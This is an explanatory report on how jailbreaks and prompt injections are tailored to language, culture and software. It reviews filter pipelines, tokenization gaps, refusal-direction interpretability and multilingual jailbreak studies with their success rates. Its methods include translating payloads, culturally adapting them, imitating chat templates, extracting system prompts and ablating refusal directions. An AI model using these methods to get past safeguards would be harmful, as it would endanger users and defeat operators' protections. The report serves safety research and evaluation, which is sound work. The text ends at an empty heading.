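# Attacks on AI Systems Tailored to Language, Culture and Software

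## What a localised attack is

A localised attack is an attempt to misuse an AI application with text tailored to the language the application works in, the culture of its users, or the software around the model. These applications, which include customer-service chats, search tools and office assistants, run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting what comes next. The text that the attacker wants the system to act on is called the payload. The same payload can fail in English and succeed in Swahili, or the reverse, because the parts of an application differ in how well they handle each language and format. Developers have built and tested most of these parts in English.

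### The path of a message

When a customer types a question to a shop's assistant, software normalises the text before it reaches the model. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a pipeline in which this step removes stray characters, standardises upper and lower case and corrects obvious typos. An input filter, which is a separate classifier, then checks the message and can block it. If the message passes, the model receives it together with the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions on the assistant's job and rules. The model may call tools, for instance to look up an order or issue a refund, and it receives each result as more text. An output filter checks the answer before the customer gets it.

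Actual systems differ slightly from this scheme. *PLLuM* (2025), which presents a family of Polish language models, describes a component named Guard that applies separate filters to every request sent to the model and every answer it returns. Guard also detects the language of the text and routes Polish, English and mixed text to different checks, so a wrong guess would send a message to the wrong checks. If an answer fails, Guard can have the model repair it and then check it again, or it can send a preset text instead.

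The tool stage can have its own checkpoint. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) examines BARBICAN, a gateway between a model's client software and the servers that offer the tools. According to its design documentation, BARBICAN decodes disguised text, labels each piece of text with its source and compares outgoing tool calls with a registered description of what each tool accepts. Pattern rules, which take little computation, and a comparison with known categories of attack settle most cases, and a small neural classifier handles the borderline ones. The paper also reports traces of the gateway running, which differ from the documentation, so simple diagrams of such a path, including the one above, may not match what the software does.

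An agent is an application that strings many tool calls together. The International Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2025), in *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, defines agents as AI systems that can plan, use tools and carry out tasks. Some operators add an agent guard, a model that decides whether each tool call is safe before the agent makes it.

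Filters are separate from refusal training, which changes the model itself. After training a model on a large amount of text, a developer trains it further on sample answers and human preferences, partly to teach it to decline harmful requests. An application can have either defence without the other. Having both is better, but they are not independent. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, warns in its classification of attacks on AI that detection systems can themselves be attacked and may fail on the same inputs as the model they monitor. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that filtering lowers the success of attacks on curated test sets, but that an output filter can miss harmful code if its syntax is valid.

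### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is a set of instructions that makes a model depart from what its operator or user asked. The injection is direct when the person using the application types it, and indirect when it arrives in a document, a web page or the result of a tool call. Both forms work because instructions and data reach the model through one channel, so text that should only be material for the task can act as a command. NIST compares this to an old flaw in databases. In an indirect injection the attacker is a third party, and the person harmed is often the user, who may only have asked the model to summarise a web page.

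Usage in the field is looser than these definitions. According to SC Media, OWASP, a foundation that publishes lists of software security risks, tied prompt injection closely to jailbreaks in 2023 but had widened its definition of prompt injection by 2025. NIST treats a jailbreak as one kind of attack by a system's user. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), a report on tests of two models in ten languages by a group of government AI safety institutes, has a single category for "jailbreaking (prompt injection)", which includes attempts to override earlier instructions and attempts to extract passwords. Percentages reported under the same label may therefore measure different things.

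Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a human or automated judge counts as successful. The rate depends on what counts as one attempt. If an attacker sends the same request in nine languages and gets an answer in one of them, the rate is about 11% if each language is a separate attempt and 100% if all nine are a single attempt. Researchers have counted both ways.

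### Three ways to fit a payload

In a harmless example, an American shop's assistant is allowed to grant refunds only within thirty days and with a receipt, and somebody sends it an English message telling it to ignore those rules.

The simplest way to localise the message is direct translation, which puts it into Swahili and changes nothing else. The shop is still American and the price is still in dollars, so this method adapts the payload only to a language.

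A second version is set in Kenya. The customer has a Kenyan name and paid by mobile phone. He or she appeals to Kenyan consumer law and writes in the tone of a customer contacting a Nairobi shop. This is cultural adaptation, in which the people, institutions, laws and customs in the text are local. The message need not be in Swahili, since many Kenyans would write it in English, so this report treats culture separately from language.

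The version tailored to software may contain no references to local culture. It uses the real name of the assistant's refund tool and supplies the values the tool requires, or it imitates the chat template, the markers the software uses to separate the operator's text from the customer's.

The three kinds of tailoring require different resources. A free translation service produces the Swahili version in seconds, but the Kenyan version requires a person or model with local knowledge. Fitting a payload to software requires information about the application that outsiders often lack. They may be able to get some of it, since NIST describes attacks designed to make a model disclose its system prompt. An attacker can also combine all three.

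Translation and adaptation are harder to separate in experiments than in the refund example. Vij and colleagues concluded that literal translation is not an adequate test. English names left in a translated prompt turned it into mixed-language input, and some of the original prompts already depended on a particular culture (a few mentioned figures from Japanese media). A test of "the same prompt in another language" can therefore include an unintended mix of languages.

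Other classifications divide these attacks differently. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) sorts them by whether they mix languages, whether they mix scripts, whether they pass through a translation, and whether the harm is universal or depends on local norms. The first three criteria subdivide attacks tailored to language, and the fourth concerns culture. Software is left out, understandably for a survey about toxic text. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* (2025) includes a scenario named "Multilingual/Obfuscated Attack", which groups the use of a foreign language with disguise. That may be a fair description of what an attacker does, but it does not fit someone whose own language is Swahili.

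### The attacker and the ordinary user

An attacker chooses a language deliberately, whereas most people who write to an assistant in Hausa or Bengali do so because it is their language. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built an experiment around this difference in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*. They had native speakers translate 315 harmful English requests into nine languages, then tested the requests on the versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 available in mid-2023. They sent each request on its own in the "unintentional" scenario and added a well-known English jailbreak text to it in the "intentional" one.

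When asked in English without jailbreak text, ChatGPT and GPT-4 each gave unsafe answers less than 1% of the time. Across the nine other languages, the average was 10.19% for ChatGPT and 5.96% for GPT-4, and in Bengali the rates were 28.25% and 12.7%. In the intentional scenario, which added jailbreak text, the averages rose to 80.92% and 40.71%. The same text raised the English rates to 72.06% and 28.25%, so the jailbreak accounted for most of the increase over plain English requests, and the language added roughly nine to twelve percentage points.

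Deng and colleagues also measured how often an attacker would succeed by trying every language and keeping whichever one worked. Even without the jailbreak text, this raised the success rate to 44.76% for ChatGPT and 27.30% for GPT-4. These rates apply to an attacker who can switch languages, but the rate that matters to a Bengali speaker is the one for Bengali.

These models are long out of date, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. The unintentional scenario also has a weakness, because its prompts come from collections of deliberately harmful requests, which ordinary people rarely write. The experiment measured what a model would answer if asked, rather than how often a Bengali speaker encounters something dangerous.

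AI systems can cause harm in ordinary use, without an attacker. Isa Inuwa-Dutse (2025), in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B Model and Safety Alignment Issues in a Low-Resource Language*, tested a freely downloadable OpenAI model in Hausa, a major language of West Africa. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, single out one failure from that work, in which the model presented toxic local products as safe for people. Someone who gets such an answer after asking about a household product has not attacked the model and has no reason to suspect the answer is wrong. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) point out that an agent may also expose sensitive data in routine use because it fails to treat the data as sensitive.

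The same weakness therefore exposes a system to attack and causes it to give ordinary users bad advice. But a remedy for one problem may not solve the other. An operator who blocks all messages in Hausa stops an attacker who chose that language, but also shuts out everyone else who speaks it.

### Why "non-English" is not one category

Researchers usually sort languages by how much digital text and other data is available for training. A low-resource language has little of it. Deng and colleagues classified languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. They counted a language as high-resource above 1%, medium-resource between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%.

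*The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) sorts languages into six classes by how much raw text and labelled data each has. It uses the number of Wikipedia pages as a proxy for raw text and the number of catalogued datasets as a proxy for labelled data, which consists of examples that people have marked up for a program to learn from.

| Class | Example languages | Share of languages | Speakers |
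|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Dahalo, Warlpiri, Bora | 88.17% | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Cherokee, Fijian, Bhojpuri | 8.93% | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | Zulu, Lao, Irish | 0.76% | 300 million |
| 3 | Indonesian, Ukrainian, Hebrew | 1.13% | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | Russian, Vietnamese, Korean | 0.72% | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | English, Spanish, Japanese | 0.28% | 2.5 billion |

The two schemes classify some languages differently. Bengali is low-resource by its share of the web archive, but the other scheme puts it in class 3 of 5, alongside Indonesian. Korean is medium-resource in one scheme and near the top in the other. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) proposes another scale, with five levels and eleven dimensions. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) analysed 150 papers that use the term "low-resource" and found little consensus on what it means. The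 value of a claim about low-resource languages therefore depends on which languages it covers.

Differences in resources do not fully explain the gaps between languages either. In the ten-language test, Vij and colleagues found safeguards slightly weaker than in English in Mandarin and Japanese as well as in Kiswahili, though every language stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English result. The kinds of failure also varied. Gibberish and invented content were more common in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili, while in Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin and some others the models gave a warning and then supplied part of the harmful instructions. Refusals in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid saying no outright. The test used one run per language on two open models, with few annotators, so the pattern is suggestive at best. A single "non-English" average would hide these differences. Even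 one language can be too broad a category. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) argues that safety research has largely overlooked Taiwanese Mandarin, although Mandarin is one of the best-resourced languages.

A model may look safe in a language because it can barely write it. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) tested versions of a small open model on 500 harmful and 200 benign Hausa prompts. The version without Hausa safety training seemed very safe by its refusal rate alone, but almost all of its refusals were of poor quality. The paper attributes this apparent safety to the model's limited Hausa. The model could lose this accidental protection if its Hausa improved.

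How much is known about a language's risks depends on who has studied it. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found a growing gap between English and other languages, with minimal attention even to other high-resource languages. Lemofouet and colleagues focused on low-resource languages, selecting 50 studies from roughly 1,500 records. They excluded studies of English alone, but English was still the most frequent language in every category (attacks, training methods and test sets). This must be partly because researchers habitually use English as the point of comparison. The lack of work on African languages is harder to explain that way. For these languages, they could name only three safety test sets, one of which covers Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala. They also included only studies published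 in English, so their review leaves out work that African or Asian researchers have published in other languages.

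## Why a filter and a model can read the same text differently

Localised attacks are usually explained by unequal coverage. A model learns many languages from general text, but its refusal training and the filters around it cover fewer. An attacker can choose the language of the payload, so some inputs will be clear to the model but not recognised as harmful. This argument is broadly sound, but each premise holds only to a degree, and research on the internal workings of models complicates the conclusion.

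### Testing the premises

Developers rarely disclose how much text in each language a model was trained on, so researchers have to estimate it. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) uses each language's share of the web archive Common Crawl as a proxy. A model's answers are better evidence of what it understands. On the harmless prompts in *TukaBench* (2026), a set of jailbreak tests in African languages, models gave more incoherent or off-target answers in African languages than in English. A language's resources do not fully predict how often such answers occur. On the benchmark's harmful prompts, Igbo had many more of them than Chichewa, although both are in its lowest resource tier.

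There is some direct evidence that classifiers cover fewer languages than models do. *AfriGuard* (2026) compares two classifiers that detect whether a model has refused a request. An existing multilingual classifier with no African-language coverage scored under 70 on F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. A new one, which the researchers trained on African languages, scored over 90. The older classifier also accepts only short inputs, which may explain some of the difference, and detecting refusals is a different task from detecting attacks.

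Refusal training is also uneven across languages. The three open models that Aziz and colleagues tested refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini on neutral sentence templates that mentioned demographic groups. GPT-5.2 refused 169 of them in English and none in Swahili, while Gemini refused none in either language. Since the templates were harmless, GPT-5.2's English refusals were mistakes, and they suggest that the model reacts partly to English wording.

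Which languages an attacker can use depends on the application, because some assistants accept any text and others block some languages. Someone who plants an injection in a web page can write it in any language but often cannot know which model will process it.

### Why the risk can peak between the extremes

To succeed against an application with an input filter, a payload has to pass the filter, make sense to the model and then get the model to comply. The chance of success is therefore a product:

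P(success) = P(passes the filter) × P(understood, given that it passed) × P(complied with, given that it was understood)

The following table uses invented numbers to show how the product behaves.

| Language | Passes the filter | Understood | Complied with | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.10 | about 0.5% |
| Moderately covered | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 9% |
| Barely covered | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 4.5% |

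An attack is about 18 times as likely to succeed in the moderately covered language as in English. It is eight times as likely to pass the filter, and the model is two and a half times as likely to comply, while comprehension is only slightly lower. In the barely covered language, the safeguards are weaker still, by a combined factor of 4.5, but comprehension falls to a ninth of its level in the moderately covered language, so the attack succeeds half as often as it does there.

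Such a peak is possible but not guaranteed. If the model understood 20% of payloads in the barely covered language instead of 10%, attacks in both languages would succeed 9% of the time. If it understood 50%, attacks in the barely covered language would succeed 22.5% of the time, compared with 9% in the other. A developer who improves a model's command of a language without improving its safeguards can therefore increase the risk, as with the model whose poor Hausa made it look safe.

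The formula is exact only if each probability is conditional on the steps before it. Suppose a filter misses 40 of 100 payloads and the model, tested without the filter, complies with 25. Multiplying the two rates predicts 10 successes, but the actual number could be anywhere from 0, if the filter blocks all 25, to 25, if it misses them all. The higher figure is a serious possibility because a filter and a model can have the same weaknesses. If the application also has an output filter, the formula needs a fourth factor.

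Published refusal rates cannot easily confirm a peak. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, measured how often Qwen2.5-14B, an open Chinese model, complied with harmful prompts. The measure counted every answer short of a refusal as compliance, so gibberish raised the rate as much as useful instructions did. The rate appeared to rise steadily as language resources shrank, from 4.9% in English to 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Ivanova also gives an attack success rate for Belarusian, which was lower, at 16%.

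Refusals can be just as misleading. In tests by Aziz and colleagues, a smaller Qwen2.5 model refused 43.5% of harmful prompts in Yoruba, its highest rate among the six low-resource languages. It also refused 39.8% of the harmless ones, so its refusals hardly depended on whether a prompt was harmful.

### How the text reaches each component

A filter and a model can split the same text differently before processing it. A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which range from whole words to fragments of a character, and looks each one up in a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually build the vocabulary from sequences common in sample text, so a common English word often gets a single token, while a word in a language rarer in that sample may need several.

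*Inherited Weights* (2026) defines a language's tokenization premium as the number of tokens a text needs in that language, divided by the number the same text needs in English. In *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026), Bengali has a premium of 1.56 with GPT-4o's tokenizer and about 4.5 with those of Qwen2.5 and Mistral. An unfamiliar script is only part of the reason for high premiums, since Yoruba, which uses the Latin alphabet, had the highest premium with GPT-4o's tokenizer.

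A low token count can mean that a tokenizer is discarding text. According to *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), Shan, a language of Myanmar, needs 19 times as many tokens as English with the GPT-2/3 tokenizer, but fewer than half as many as English with the tokenizer of multilingual BERT, an older model. That low count might not reflect efficiency. *Inherited Weights* reports that a tokenizer without the right script may replace a long stretch of text with a single "unknown" token. With one vocabulary, this happened to as much as half of the text in non-Latin scripts.

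A filter and the model behind it may use different tokenizers. A filter whose vocabulary lacks the Amharic script could receive only unknown tokens from a sentence that the model can process in full. Length limits can have a similar effect. If a filter accepts 512 tokens and Bengali needs 4.5 times as many tokens as English, the filter covers only as much of a Bengali message as would fit in about 114 tokens in English. Splitting text into many small tokens can also impair the model's understanding, so it does not always help the attacker.

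### Shared concepts and the refusal direction

A model turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises that list through a series of layers. Researchers call these lists internal states and treat them as points in a space with thousands of dimensions, where prompts the model processes similarly lie close together.

A model's internal states for requests in different languages tend to become more similar in the middle layers. Kompella and Mahajan (2026) studied this in Sarvam-30B, an open model for English and the major languages of India, in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*. They trained a simple classifier to identify which of six languages a prompt was in from the model's internal states. It was right 99.6% of the time at layer 1, 40% at layer 11 and 96% at layer 18, the last layer (guessing would give 17%). The middle layers therefore contain less information about the language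 and, presumably, more about the meaning.

Some languages converge with English more than others. In a comparison with English reported in *Geometric Representations of African Languages* (2026), a classifier at one layer scored 71% in Danish, 61% in Swahili, 54% in Amharic and 26% in Yoruba, with chance at 25%. Differences in resources, tokenisation or translation quality could explain this order.

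Refusal also has a location in this space. Researchers run a model on many harmful and many harmless prompts and subtract one average from the other:

refusal direction = average state for harmful prompts − average state for harmless prompts

The result is an arrow that points from the harmless prompts towards the harmful ones. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that adding this arrow to a model's internal states made it refuse harmless instructions, and removing it suppressed refusals. Both operations require access to those internal states, but they can test whether the arrow causes refusals, which a record of the model's answers cannot do.

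*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment in 14 languages. Removing the English direction weakened refusal in all the others, and directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked about as well. The directions from different languages were roughly parallel. It is therefore puzzling that refusals are weaker outside English, since the mechanism seems to be available in all of these languages.

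Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to poor separation between harmful and harmless prompts. Outside English, the two lie closer together, so the model has more trouble distinguishing them. On a scale where higher values mean cleaner separation, Llama 3.1 scored 0.50 in English and between 0.22 and 0.24 in German, Thai and Chinese. But separation by this measure cannot be the whole explanation, because Llama scored higher in Yoruba (0.32) than in German, yet complied with 82.9% of harmful prompts in Yoruba and 3.5% in German.

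Aziz and colleagues disagree with it more directly. They computed a direction from ten high-resource languages and scored prompts in 23 languages by how far they lay along it. In most of these languages, a random harmful prompt outscored a random harmless one more than 85% of the time, even where the model seldom refused. But harmful prompts scored lower overall in low-resource languages. Suppose a model refuses above a score of 5, harmful prompts average 7 in English and 4 in Khmer, and harmless ones average 1 in both. The model could distinguish the two kinds in Khmer but would still answer most of the harmful ones.

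When Aziz and colleagues added the direction, the models again refused many of the prompts they had failed to refuse, though low-resource languages needed more of it. This is evidence that the direction helps cause refusals, but some failures remained. The team's classifier had flagged about two thirds of the harmful prompts that Qwen2.5 still did not refuse after the full repair, but adding the direction had not made the model refuse them. The models tested had only seven to nine billion parameters and date from 2024, so larger current systems may behave differently.

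Kompella and Mahajan locate the failure more precisely in Sarvam-30B. In the middle layers, the direction for harm was nearly the same in English and the Indian languages, with a cosine similarity of about 0.90 (1 means parallel and 0 means at right angles). The change that produces a refusal came in later layers and was almost at right angles to the harm direction. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) had already found something similar in other models. Adding the harm direction at every step of the answer made Sarvam refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, but only 4% of benign ones. A random direction of the same size had an effect in about 13% of cases. This model therefore detects harm in every language tested, but detecting it does not reliably lead to a refusal.

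*When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026) found that languages share safety-related components most in the middle layers, while safety signals are strongest in the late layers. In Llama and Qwen, the late safety components were also entangled with the components that mark which language is in use, but in Google's Gemma they stayed largely separate.

The argument from unequal coverage therefore needs correcting. A filter that lets a payload through has failed to detect it, but a model may detect the harm and still comply.

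### The study of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) looked for this break in four African languages in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. Their dataset, LoDNA, starts from Do-Not-Answer, a collection of English prompts that a safe model should decline. They ran the prompts through Google Translate, and native speakers corrected the output to produce literal versions. Native speakers on the team then rewrote each one as people in their community might phrase it. Some rewrites were slight, such as one Swahili pair where only the word for "fake" changed. For Twi, the team also adapted a small set of English prompts that a community had contributed.

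The team measured internal states in three open models of seven to eight billion parameters. They computed the refusal direction from English prompts, and then a corresponding arrow for each African language, from its safe prompts to its harmful ones. The main measure is the retained component:

retained component = (English arrow · other arrow) ÷ (English arrow · English arrow) × 100%

The dots stand for the dot product, which here measures how far one arrow extends along the other. At 100%, harmful prompts in the other language shift the model's state along the English direction as far as English ones do. At 0%, they do not shift it along that direction at all, and a negative value means they shift it the opposite way. The table gives results at layer 16, with the literal version first and the localised version second.

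| Language | Mistral | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 2.1% / 1.9% | −7.4% / −7.6% | −1.2% / 0.5% |
| Hausa | −0.6% / −2.9% | −1.6% / −3.7% | 1.0% / −2.2% |
| Swahili | −7.4% / −7.7% | 27.3% / 27.7% | −1.1% / −2.3% |
| Twi | 3.7% / 2.4% | 5.8% / 4.9% | 8.6% / 6.6% |

All the values are below 10% except those for Swahili in Llama, and half of them are negative. They describe an internal signal, so "under 10%" does not mean that the models refused a tenth as often as in English. To measure behaviour, Oppong and colleagues calculated the probability that a model would begin its answer with a standard refusal phrase, which averaged 1.05% for literal prompts and 1.15% for localised ones. They give no English figure, and the method misses refusals that are worded differently or written in an unexpected language. Qwen, for instance, sometimes answered Twi prompts in French.

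Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models encode the harmful concept but do not pass it on to the refusal mechanism. As evidence, they cite the cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.996 between the arrows for literal and localised prompts. This is weak support because both arrows belong to the same language and start from the same average of safe prompts, and the two versions of a prompt may differ by a single word. The arrows would probably be similar whether or not the model registered any harm. The team also cites a Swahili request for help in selling stolen goods, which Mistral agreed to in Swahili they describe as coherent. But in their note under the example, they write that the model had only a limited understanding of the prompt.

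The evidence is correlational, as Oppong and colleagues acknowledge. They did not change the internal signal to see whether refusals returned, so they cannot show that its weakness causes the failures. They also cannot tell whether a connection is broken or the safety training never covered the language. Separating the two would require a comparison language with moderate resources and proper safety training, and they say that no open model of this size offers one. Amharic text also breaks into so many tokens that the internal states may be distorted from the start. Measuring at a single layer is risky too. Ivanova found that the Bashkir refusal signal matched the English one best at layers 35 to 40, well past layer 30, where the main measurement took place.

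The choice of safe prompts may be a bigger problem. The English prompts came from a collection made for safety research, the Twi prompts from a corpus of translated sentences, and those in the other languages from general instruction data. Each arrow therefore reflects differences in topic and style as well as harm.

This could explain a conflict with the results of Aziz and colleagues, who used the same Llama and Qwen models and also tested Swahili and Amharic. A small retained component is compatible with their results, because harmful prompts can score consistently higher than harmless ones by a narrow margin. A negative component is harder to reconcile, because it means harmful prompts scored lower on average. For Swahili in Qwen, the two teams measured at almost the same depth (layers 15 and 16) but got opposite results. Aziz and colleagues took their harmful and harmless prompts from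 the same translated collections in every language, so their comparison is fairer. They also used a direction pooled from ten languages instead of English alone, and nobody has yet tested which difference matters.

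## Whether translation gets a refused request answered

In 2023, two teams showed that ChatGPT and GPT-4 would sometimes answer a harmful request in another language after refusing it in English. In newer experiments, plain translation has worked from a few per cent to more than 40% of the time. Much of that variation comes from differences in how the researchers ran their tests.

### The results from 2023

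Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, translated harmful requests from AdvBench, a public English test set, and sent them to GPT-4. In low-resource languages, GPT-4 gave usable help towards the harmful goal 79% of the time, a rate that matched or beat the best jailbreaks then known. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) gives the English rate as under 1%, and Lemofouet and colleagues put the rate for high-resource languages below 15%. The 79% figure applies to low-resource languages as a group, not to any single one.

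In a small first trial, Deng and colleagues found that the average share of unsafe answers rose from about 11% in high-resource languages to 55% in low-resource ones. They then built MultiJail, the set of native-speaker translations described earlier, which later researchers have reused. On this larger set, GPT-4's average share of unsafe answers was only about 6% when the prompts contained no jailbreak text.

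Two experiments in the same year found success rates of 79% and 6% against GPT-4. MultiJail includes well-resourced languages such as Chinese and Italian, which lowers its average, but GPT-4's rate in Bengali was also far below 79%. The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences in the requests, the low-resource languages tested and how each team counted a success. OpenAI has long since replaced GPT-4.

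### Single translated requests on newer models

In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) tested seven commercial models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, with requests from MultiJail. They translated the requests into Afrikaans, Swahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu with Google Translate and sent each one as a single message. Only DeepSeek gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, at 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Swahili. They conclude that translation alone no longer gets past the safeguards of current models.

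Their sample was only 47 requests, because they translated each request back into English and kept only those that scored well above average on three measures of similarity to the original. The DeepSeek rate in isiZulu therefore amounts to about eight requests. Differences between languages in the share of harmful answers were not statistically significant (p = 0.089), but a test of this size could easily miss a moderate effect. Every model had its lowest rate in English, which hints that language does have an effect.

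The improvement since 2023 is also smaller than they suggest, because plain translation was already a fairly weak attack on this test set then. They contrast their results with a rate of 83.49% that Deng and colleagues reported for an older ChatGPT model in Swahili. That figure must belong to the condition with added jailbreak text, because ChatGPT averaged 10.19% across the nine languages under plain translation. Swahili at 83.49% and Bengali at 28.25% would push that average above 12% even if the other seven languages scored zero.

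*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) found a similar rate in a small experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, an open Meta model, using 75 requests from HarmBench, another public test set. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, but gave 35 in 375 attempts (9.3%) across Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The rate varied little between languages, from 6.7% in Tagalog to 10.7% in Swahili and Bengali. A small automated classifier labelled the answers and no native speaker checked its labels, so a few of the 35 may be errors.

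The largest of these studies, *Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026), found much higher rates. Migone tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages, and measured how often requests that a model had handled safely in English got an unsafe answer when translated. The mean rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%. This method excludes requests that a model would have answered unsafely in English, so it probably does not explain why the rates are so high.

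The risk was concentrated in certain language families, and the pattern was broadly similar across models. But Migone warns that the ordering of families is confounded with degenerate (garbled) translations, so a family could rank as risky partly because its requests were garbled when they reached the models. The differences between models in this ordering remained after all his statistical controls. However, his rates do not support a ranking of the models themselves, because nine of the ten changed rank when he estimated the same quantity in three ways.

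Migone works for a company with an interest in the result. A press release from Welo Data (2026) names him as its vice-president of research and innovation, and MultiLingual's *New Welo Data Research Finds LLM Safety Does Not Reliably Transfer* describes the company as a supplier of multilingual training data. A finding that models need more safety data in many languages helps sell that product. The figures still deserve consideration, but an independent replication would make them more convincing.

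Welo Data (2025) announced a similar study in November 2025, eleven months before Migone's paper. According to MultiLingual, that study covered ten models and 79 languages, with 210,000 model-prompt pairs. If Migone's paper analyses the same answers, as the matching numbers suggest, its models date from 2025 or earlier. The announcement named another employee, David Harper, as lead author, while Migone is the paper's only author.

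### The joint test by government institutes

The ten-language test by Vij and colleagues gave the most reassuring result, with every language within about 10 to 15% of English. It covered Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, and the institutes translated or checked over 6,000 prompts. Human annotators judged an answer acceptable if it was both safe and relevant. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, but the report does not identify which model scored higher.

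These percentages are hard to compare with the attack success rates above. An answer could be unacceptable because it was off topic, so an 85.1% acceptable rate does not mean that 14.9% of answers were harmful. Some prompts were also harmless, and a model can answer those acceptably without any safeguards. If most languages do well on the harmless prompts, the average will understate the gap between languages on harmful requests.

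Some results were well below the averages. On the jailbreak and prompt-injection prompts, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Swahili. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points within a single category of harm. On privacy, English did worse than other languages, about 8% below the best-performing language for one model and 14% below for the other.

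The annotators found no overall gap between Cantonese and English. A model was as likely to fail only in Cantonese as only in English. The Cantonese prompts covered only privacy, sensitive information and intellectual property, not the category where models did worst in other languages.

The full report appeared in 2026 but covers two open models from 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) had already described the exercise in February of that year.

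### Longer conversations and better translations

Marx and Dunaiski found far higher success rates when a request was spread over several messages. They took 55 conversations from a collection of 537 in which people had already got harmful answers in English. In an automated version, they sent the messages in a fixed order, either in the original English or in machine translation. In a second version, native speakers corrected the opening message and carried on the conversation themselves, for up to ten messages.

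| Language | Fixed messages | Native speakers | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% | +15.3 |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | +20.0 |
| Swahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | +1.0 |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | +12.7 |
| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | +12.3 |

With fixed messages, translation made these conversations less successful on average. English had the highest success rate, and the two languages with the least web text had the lowest. Part of this difference is due to selection, because the collection included only conversations that had worked in English. The models also gave more irrelevant or nonsensical answers in isiXhosa and isiZulu, which suggests that the meaning of the requests was often lost.

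The reported average success rate across all five languages rose from 59.8% with fixed messages to 75.8% with native speakers. Most of this increase may have come from the native speakers' freedom to react to the model's answers. The English conversations needed no translation, yet their success rate rose by 15.3 points, more than in any other language except Afrikaans. This is a reason to doubt Marx and Dunaiski's conclusion that translation quality decides whether such an attack succeeds.

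The two averages also cover different models. The rates for fixed messages all correspond to whole numbers of conversations out of 385, or 55 on each of seven models, but the native speakers used only three of those models. The three leave out both the most resistant model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the two most vulnerable, so it is unclear whether this raises or lowers the native speakers' average. The averages are also weighted differently. A plain average of the five native-speaker rates is 72.1%, so the 75.8% figure presumably gives more weight to languages with more conversations.

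Success rates depended heavily on the tester. They ranged from 29% to 79% among the three isiZulu speakers, and only one speaker tested in Swahili. The speakers also judged whether their own conversations had succeeded, which could have inflated the rates.

Marx and Dunaiski report correlations of 0.87 to 0.92 between translation quality and success with fixed messages. But a language with little web text is likely to have both poorer machine translation and models that understand it less well, and a correlation across so few languages cannot separate the two. A better test would be to send the same models both machine and professional translations of the same fixed messages.

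Other research found the opposite order of languages. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) summarises automated multi-turn tests by Singhania and colleagues (2025), in which attacks succeeded about 68% of the time in languages with non-Latin scripts and 41% in English. They included Japanese, which models handle much better than isiXhosa. A longer conversation may therefore add to the effect of using a language that the model handles well, while in one it handles poorly, each further message is another chance for the meaning to get lost.

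### Requests that the model does not understand

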